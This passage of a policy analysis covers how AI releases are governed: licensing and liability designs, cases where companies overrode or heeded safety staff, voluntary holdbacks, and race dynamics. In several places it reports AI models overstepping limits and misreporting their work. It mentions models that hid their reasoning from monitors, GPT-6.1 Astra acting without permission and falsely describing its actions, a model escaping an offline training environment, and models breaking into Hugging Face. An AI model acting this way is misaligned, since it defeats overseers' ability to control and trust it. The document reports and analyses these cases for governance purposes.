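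De Mooy would also let a model be released automatically when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. This protects companies from officials who stall for political reasons, but it gives a company a reason to submit Kestrel when reviewers are busiest. Congress could set the default according to whether a mistake can be undone. If the review period ended without a decision, the company could offer Kestrel on its own computers but could not publish the weights.

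### Designs short of a license

The government could require a test without making approval a condition of release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model but would not let it block a release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could launch anyway. The institute concluded that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. Even after a completed test, the developer's chief executive would decide whether to launch, but would at least have to explain a launch that went against the government's findings.

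A company could also sign a contract that lets an outside evaluator block a launch. Kestrel's maker, for example, might agree not to release the model until a testing firm had certified the safeguards. This needs no new law, and the evaluator would not answer to the president. But the company would choose the firm, pay it and decide whether to renew the contract, so a firm that refused too often could lose the contract. If the company launched without the certificate, the firm would have to sue its client to enforce the agreement. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they test. If the company put the certification requirement in its published safety framework, the requirement would also be binding under SB 53.

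Letting the government shut down models after release, rather than requiring approval beforehand, would avoid delaying safe models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, far more than SB 53 allows. But the bill would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. A shutdown order also could not stop people from running copies of a model whose weights were public.

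Liability would leave the release decision with the company and make it pay for any harm. The SAFE AI Act would give the government a veto and also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Companies would have a reason to look for dangers that no official had thought of. But liability works badly for the largest disasters. In the $500 billion attack example, Kestrel's maker could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt, so launching would still look profitable. The victims would also have to prove that the attackers had used Kestrel, and the bill's rule on unintended actions might not apply if a criminal had directed the model at every step.

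Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap, because an insurer that expected to pay for an attack would want to inspect the safeguards first. Operators of American nuclear power plants need a license, and the law also makes them contribute to a common fund for accidents. That fund and their own insurance together come to about $16 billion. This would cover a small part of a $500 billion disaster, so the rest of the protection has to come from preventing the accident.

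## Have developers overridden their own safety staff?

How much the public needs an outside veto over Kestrel's release depends partly on what companies do when their own safety staff object. In the clearest override, safety staff recommend against a release and someone senior releases the model anyway. Only a few public cases come close to that. In others, a company skipped a review that its rules required or cut the time for testing, so the staff had less chance to object. Employees have also criticized their company's whole approach to safety without naming a decision that went wrong.

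Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024, and several of its former executives and directors testified under oath at the trial in April and May 2026. Other developers may have had just as many disputes that never went to court.

### Skipped reviews

Before OpenAI had its Safety Advisory Group, it shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the DSB's clearance. Microsoft told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had not used OpenAI's models. It then corrected itself and confirmed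 that it had used an early version of GPT-4 that the DSB had not yet reviewed.

Microsoft made this decision, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI's executives ignore their own staff. Their failure was in communication, as OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Sam Altman. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Windows Central, treats the test as a major breach of confidence. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the trial that the model was not a huge risk. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she objected to the precedent because the company would need reliable safety processes once its models became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion," the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

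The Wall Street Journal also reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board the DSB had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. This doesn't show that OpenAI released the other two without approval. But a board will struggle to make good use of its power to reverse a release if it wrongly believes that reviewers have approved something.

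A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati complained more broadly that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

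Tasha McCauley, a former director, gave similar testimony and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. SarkariForms reports that she said the dispute concerned the model's launch in India, but this report seems to conflate the launch with Microsoft's test a year earlier. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, when Molo put this to an expert witness on nonprofit boards, the witness said that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened. Molo's contention is not testimony, and Murati's answer, which was about what Altman told her, does not establish that the model skipped the review.

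The board had learned of a breach of the DSB's rules before it dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to an excerpt from the book *Empire of AI* summarized in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The directors thought he had not been forthcoming about this and other matters. In May 2026, the judge in Musk's case accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the DSB.

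### Warnings that managers rejected

The closest case to a full override happened at Google. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had assessed the risks of Bard, the company's first competitor to ChatGPT, and recommended in March blocking its release. According to two people familiar with the process, Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' team, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google released Bard on March 21.

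Gennai disputed this account. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks. Google said it had limited the release because of these internal debates. The reviewers were worried about false and harmful statements, which are far less serious than helping someone make a biological weapon. Still, the case shows a risk of relying on a veto for the head of safety. If the disputed account is right, the objection never got past the head of the reviewers' own team, so giving that person a veto would have changed nothing. The reviewers would have needed a way to take their recommendation to someone else.

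OpenAI has admitted to making the wrong decision in a milder case. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering, so that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it. The company did not name the person who made the decision.

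These testers had not recommended against the release, as far as OpenAI's account shows, and they were judging how the model behaved in conversation, not whether it could cause mass harm. The case is still useful because it shows that the company gave more weight to a trial with numbers than to the testers' impressions. The trial measured whether people liked the update, and people tend to like flattery, so it could not resolve the testers' concern. OpenAI later promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers looked good.

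The warning with the worst consequences came months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026, says the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no further security measures.

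The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than most accounts from unnamed employees. It also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged that its security practices needed to improve faster. OpenAI later paused training of its most advanced models, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised.

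A planned release date seems to have determined how carefully OpenAI ran its tests, even though nobody in this dispute was deciding whether to release a model. A veto over the release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The argument that a single chief executive can be held to account for a release is weaker when other people make the decisions that turn out to matter most.

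### Shorter tests

A company can also avoid a warning by leaving testers too little time to find problems. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The Post and The Decoder both reported that the team finished the tests in about a week. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests were done, and one employee said, "We basically failed at the process."

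The Sun Journal printed a detailed defense from an OpenAI representative. He said he had realized in April that the schedule would be tight and had agreed with Murati and other leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests revealed anything alarming. The team also practiced for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, arranged for human evaluators in several cities, and gave the SAG advance notice. The evaluators alone cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

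The fallback was a good idea because the company could keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed its tests, so a bad result would have been much easier to report. It could not help with problems that take longer than a week to find. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium," the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release, and nobody has reported that executives rejected a finding from the tests.

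The Decoder suggested that OpenAI rushed either because it was being reckless or because its managers thought fears about current models were exaggerated. The managers may also have thought a week was enough for a model not much more capable than GPT-4, which had already been public for over a year. That view would have been reasonable if the team had been free to ask for more time.

By April 2025 OpenAI had shortened testing for other models too. The Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine its newest models, including o3, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can run known tests faster, but it helps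 less when a tester needs several weeks to think of a new attack.

Complaints of this kind don't include a specific recommendation that was overridden, but they are easier to check than most. A company could publish how many days its testers asked for, how many they got, and whether the version they tested was the one it released.

### Resignations and anonymous warnings

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for some time (Fortune, 2025).

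Leike's dispute with OpenAI's leadership was about priorities, and despite the timing of his resignation, he did not say it was a protest against the GPT-4o launch. Fortune reported that his team never received the 20 percent of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. If so, executives broke a specific promise to their safety staff, though it concerned research and not a release. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the Superalignment team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

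David Robinson was in a better position to know about individual releases. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected above all to OpenAI releasing systems first and then finding and fixing their problems, because he expected the failures to grow more serious as the models became more capable.

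The passages quoted in these reports do not include a case in which OpenAI released a model against its safety staff's advice. Robinson would probably have known about some overrides if there had been several among those 12 launches, so this suggests they were uncommon. The evidence is weak, though, because he may have had a legal duty to keep internal advice confidential. His argument also doesn't depend on overrides, since safety staff who shared the company's optimism might have approved every launch and still been wrong. OpenAI told reporters that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

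*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models, and others wanted to keep the best models for internal use. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

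Mills names no release that went ahead over the staff's objections. The models in question were still unreleased, and the employees feared what executives would do next. The companies might have been holding the models back because executives and staff agreed about the danger. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. The spokesperson added, correctly, that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe," so there is reason to ask whether executives have also overridden objections to internal use.

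IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* pointed out that neither company answered the specific charge about profits in the article. It also reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Congressional hearings could be valuable because members could ask each witness which model was involved, what staff had advised and who had rejected that advice.

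Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned publicly in February 2026. He wrote in his letter that he had often seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. The letter does not show whether Anthropic had ever released a model against his advice.

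### Why nobody knows how often it happens

The table sorts these cases by whether anyone rejected advice against a release.

| Case | Who objected | Who decided | Was it advice against a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Yes, against a limited test by a partner company |
| Bard, March 2023 | Two reviewers | The head of their team, then Google | Yes, though the head of the team disputes the account |
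| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Murati, over whether the DSB had to review it | Altman, according to Musk's lawyer | No |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety testers, over the schedule | OpenAI's leaders | No |
| o3, April 2025 | Testers, over the schedule | OpenAI | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI | Partly, since they expressed doubts |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees | OpenAI executives | No |
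| Leike, Robinson, Sharma and the Axios sources | Current and former staff | No decision named | No |

The list is too short to show how often executives override their safety staff, and it is unrepresentative because executives who accept their staff's advice rarely make the news. Suppose safety staff object to ten of a company's releases, and executives accept eight of the objections and override two. If one override leaks, the public hears about a company that ignored its staff, even though it usually listened to them. A more secretive company could override all ten objections and keep a good reputation because none of the overrides leaked.

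How much the public learns about these disputes depends on what employees can safely say. In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and several current employees endorsed the group's letter anonymously for fear of retaliation. Staff who refused to sign had risked losing shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, but the agreements may have kept earlier disputes hidden.

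In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's safety committees that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers deny any deliberate wrongdoing, and outsiders cannot judge who is right. The researchers also wrote that until that week they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which is some evidence in the company's favor. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, employees who were unsure what the three had done wrong might say less.

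### When an override is a mistake

Safety staff will sometimes be wrong, so a company that never overrode them would be treating their advice as a veto. Suppose they object to 70 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, the invented rates from the second-signature example. If 20 out of 100 models are unsafe, the staff object on average to 14 unsafe models and 8 safe ones, so 36 percent of their objections are mistaken. If only 5 out of 100 are unsafe, they object on average to 3.5 unsafe models and 9.5 safe ones, and the mistaken share rises to 73 percent.

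Executives should not ignore most objections even in the second case, because a model that staff object to still has a 27 percent chance of being unsafe. That is well above the 10 percent cutoff that applies when a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a wrong delay. Executives therefore need evidence that separates the mistaken objections from the sound ones. A new test showing that Kestrel's safeguards stop the attack that worried the staff would be a good reason to overrule them, but the launch date or a trial showing that customers like the model would not.

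Given the same numbers, a year without trouble after a release is weak evidence that the decision to release was sound. Executives who overrode every objection in the second case would avoid trouble by luck about three times out of four, and might come to believe that their staff worry too much. Microsoft's test in India apparently did no great harm, but that doesn't make skipping the review a good decision. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is unusual because the problem the testers had noticed appeared within days, so OpenAI could see that they had been right.

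### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a complete record of release decisions, including decisions to delay or cancel. For each one, it would need to show:

- what the safety staff recommended before the decision, and how confident they were
- how much time they asked for and how much they got
- who made the decision, and the reasons given at the time
- whether the company changed the model or its safeguards in response
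- whether the problem that the staff predicted later appeared

Companies already have some of this information, including OpenAI's record of its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and the staff criticisms that Anthropic sends to its board. An independent group could count the objections and overrides without publishing anything that would help an attacker. OpenAI would be a natural place to start because, as Korbak and colleagues note, Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. In October, OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

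The count would have to cover many releases. If the records for the 12 launches that Robinson worked on showed no overrides, the true rate could still be as high as 22 percent, because a company with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of no overrides in 12 launches. Combining the records of several companies would give a more precise estimate, though it could hide one company that was much worse than the rest.

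A low rate could also mean that staff had stopped objecting after seeing a few objections fail. Every launch would then appear to have their support. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had withheld an objection in the past year, and why. It should include former staff, and the company should release them from any agreement that would stop them from answering.

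## Do developers hold models back when no law makes them?

Companies announce when they hold a model back, but the public usually learns about overrides through leaks. The record of voluntary restraint is therefore more complete, and more flattering to the companies, than the record of overrides. The best-documented cases of restraint come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most date from 2026.

### Delays before 2026

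In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it considered the model too dangerous to release. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that the worry was reasonable because OpenAI did not know what it had built.

Anthropic gave up more in 2022 by holding back the first version of Claude. It finished training the model that summer, when it had about 50 employees, and Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and that the company had been unsure how safe the technology was. He also wanted to avoid starting a race between AI companies, but ChatGPT's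 launch started one.

The reporting is clearest about who did what in a shorter delay, in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei let his staff delay the launch at an inconvenient time, but he did not have to decide whether to release a model they had found to be dangerous.

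### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. The model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic wanted security firms to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Amodei later put the delay at four months from a planned February release, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

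The February date is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's safety document for the model. According to a passage from it quoted by the online commenter joanv, an early version became available inside the company on February 24, so a public launch that month would have allowed at most four days of internal use. If the delay began with the April announcement, the public waited about two months, and Anthropic's employees were using the model throughout that time.

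R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision along with safety, because Anthropic was already restricting some heavy uses of its subscriptions. But the danger was real. Mowshowitz points out that the world's biggest technology and security firms joined the program and would soon have noticed if the flaws were imaginary. The restriction was imperfect, since an unauthorized group got access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

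### Pauses in training

After its models caused a serious security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. On August 7 the company also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of that model's hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily.

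OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figures. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's launch on September 3, at first only to selected customers. That was 27 days after the slowdown began, but the original timing of the launch was unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a delay.

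The Astra slowdown was not entirely voluntary. Fortune notes that OpenAI had committed in its own framework to pausing development of a model at the "Critical" level, and that breaking this commitment might have led to a penalty under California's SB 53.

A second pause followed in September, after a model in training reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to keep offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either this alert had a lower priority or the staff missed the deadline.

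OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and letting them use tools. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI set no date for resuming and would decide for itself when it had met this condition.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." His criticism is fair, because a company that slows down mainly after incidents is relying on the first ones to be small.

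### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model persisted with difficult tasks better than its predecessors, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

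Beaumont writes that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. OpenAI did not say whether the researchers had recommended withholding the model or who made the final decision.

Customers still had new models to buy. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before the announcement (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so OpenAI went a month or two without an upgrade to its best model. It also did not lose all it had spent on GPT-6.1, because it planned to find the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

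Withholding the model also made commercial sense, because few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it. A model like Kestrel would be a harder test of a developer's restraint, since its customers would be very happy with it and the harm would fall on other people. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with extra safeguards despite its hacking abilities, is closer to Kestrel. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

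The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra covered only the public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, although most of its recent incidents happened in internal tests.

### Anthropic's delays after its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a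 few months apart.

Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some models because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Other launches went ahead, including updates to Mythos and Fable on November 9. A company can still use a model it hasn't released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had reserved for internal use in August.

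Under the third measure, which applies to internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller research projects will continue during the training delay. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to notice a problem before a faulty model is used to help build its successor. But Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that the company has not promised to let anyone check.

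Tech Trenches raises the same objection to the training delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's October 26 prospectus, in which the company had already told investors about it. Misleading investors in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, even if outsiders cannot confirm its length.

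| Case | Who decided | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Amodei | Roughly six months | Probably billions of dollars |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Amodei, after a warning from safety staff | About a week | No figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not stated | Two to four months | Part of a lead of several months |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Not stated | Unclear, but at most 27 days after the slowdown began | "Great cost and delays" to research |
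| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Not stated | No end date announced in advance | "Real competitive cost" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not stated | Never released | A month or two without an upgrade |
| Anthropic's next training run | Not stated, though Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | "Costly delays" |

### How far the record can be trusted

These cases show that companies sometimes hold models back even when no law forces them to. They cannot show how often companies release models they should have withheld, because companies do not announce those mistakes.

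It is also hard to tell from these cases who inside a company deserves credit for holding a model back. If OpenAI's safety staff recommended withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and the chief executive reluctantly agreed, the case suggests that the staff have real influence, but if he had already decided to withhold it, the case suggests that he can be cautious without them. The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only case with a public account that separates the warning from the decision to delay.

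Most of the delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the company remained among the leading developers. Delaying the first Claude cost Anthropic far more commercially, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not have known that ChatGPT would be such a success. No company has yet knowingly given up its place among the leaders to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Public shareholders have barely tested this restraint either. Anthropic had planned its training delay before the listing. Its shares rose 15.9 percent the day Amodei published his essay, but a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The founders' votes protect the company from a shareholder revolt, but a long fall in the share price would still hurt employees who own stock and make it harder to raise money. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei himself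 as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

### Why two careful companies might both release

Competition can lead companies to release models that they would all prefer to hold back. Suppose Kestrel's maker and a rival have equally good models, and each can release now or spend three months improving its safeguards. Their customers are worth $4 billion in total. The companies share them equally if they make the same choice, but if only one releases now, it gets them all. Releasing now also costs a company $1 billion in expected fines and lawsuits. The table shows each company's profit, using these invented numbers.

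| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Kestrel's maker waits** | Each earns $2 billion | Kestrel's maker earns nothing, rival earns $3 billion |
| **Kestrel's maker releases now** | Kestrel's maker earns $3 billion, rival earns nothing | Each earns $1 billion |

If the rival waits, Kestrel's maker earns $3 billion by releasing and $2 billion by waiting. If the rival releases, Kestrel's maker earns $1 billion by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing earns it $1 billion more either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore release and earn $1 billion each, although each would have earned $2 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses as well, from damage to hospitals that the table leaves out because neither company has to pay for it.

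Different numbers can change the result. If fines and lawsuits cost more than $2 billion, each company would do better to wait, whatever the other did. If the rival were six months behind, Kestrel's maker could wait the three months without losing any customers.

The companies also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose each will wait only if the other has waited every time before. A company that stops waiting then gains $1 billion once and loses $1 billion on every later model. This could keep both waiting, but only if each can see what the other is doing and neither expects one model to win the race for good. Anthropic doubts that the first condition holds for training. Olson and Schechner of The Wall Street Journal quote a June 2026 post in which the company wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos."

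OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back at times, so they must care about more than short-term profit. Their executives may care about the harm a model could do, and caution can attract staff. Amodei writes in his November essay that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies usually take an interest in the same practice. This pressure probably works well for inexpensive practices, but attracting recruits is unlikely to make up for losing a multibillion-dollar market.

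### Rules for when a rival goes first

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this problem into their safety rules. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with a rival that releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may require weaker safeguards for the same type of danger, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
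- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this.

The third condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to that company's level. Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 95 percent of attacks, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50 percent. Safeguards that stop 60 percent would satisfy the third condition. The first condition would then have to prevent the change if it added real danger, but OpenAI's leadership would judge whether it did, and the company's sales would depend on the answer. The second condition would at least let outsiders challenge that judgment.

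When Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy now commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead and the danger is serious. According to the payoff table, a developer loses least by waiting in those situations. Anthropic can still pause in other situations, but it hasn't promised to.

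OpenAI starts with a fixed standard and needs evidence about a rival to lower it, while Anthropic has no commitment to delay when the race is close. The main check on Anthropic in that situation is that its board and the trust must approve a case that relies heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI's rule is stronger as written, but Anthropic's may more accurately reflect what a company would do if it were about to lose its lead.

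### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that the leading developers agree on limits. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to restrict how far AI can surpass human abilities, with limits that could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

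The proposal is meant to address the prisoner's dilemma. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. With a common threshold, Kestrel's maker would know what its rival had agreed to do, and neither would lose customers by keeping its word.

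But an agreement changes companies' incentives only if breaking it has consequences. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A company could sign, wait for its rivals to slow down, and continue training in secret.

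The suggested measure has problems too. OpenAI would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on private code, so nobody else can reproduce them. A common set of texts, kept by an outside tester, would solve that last problem.

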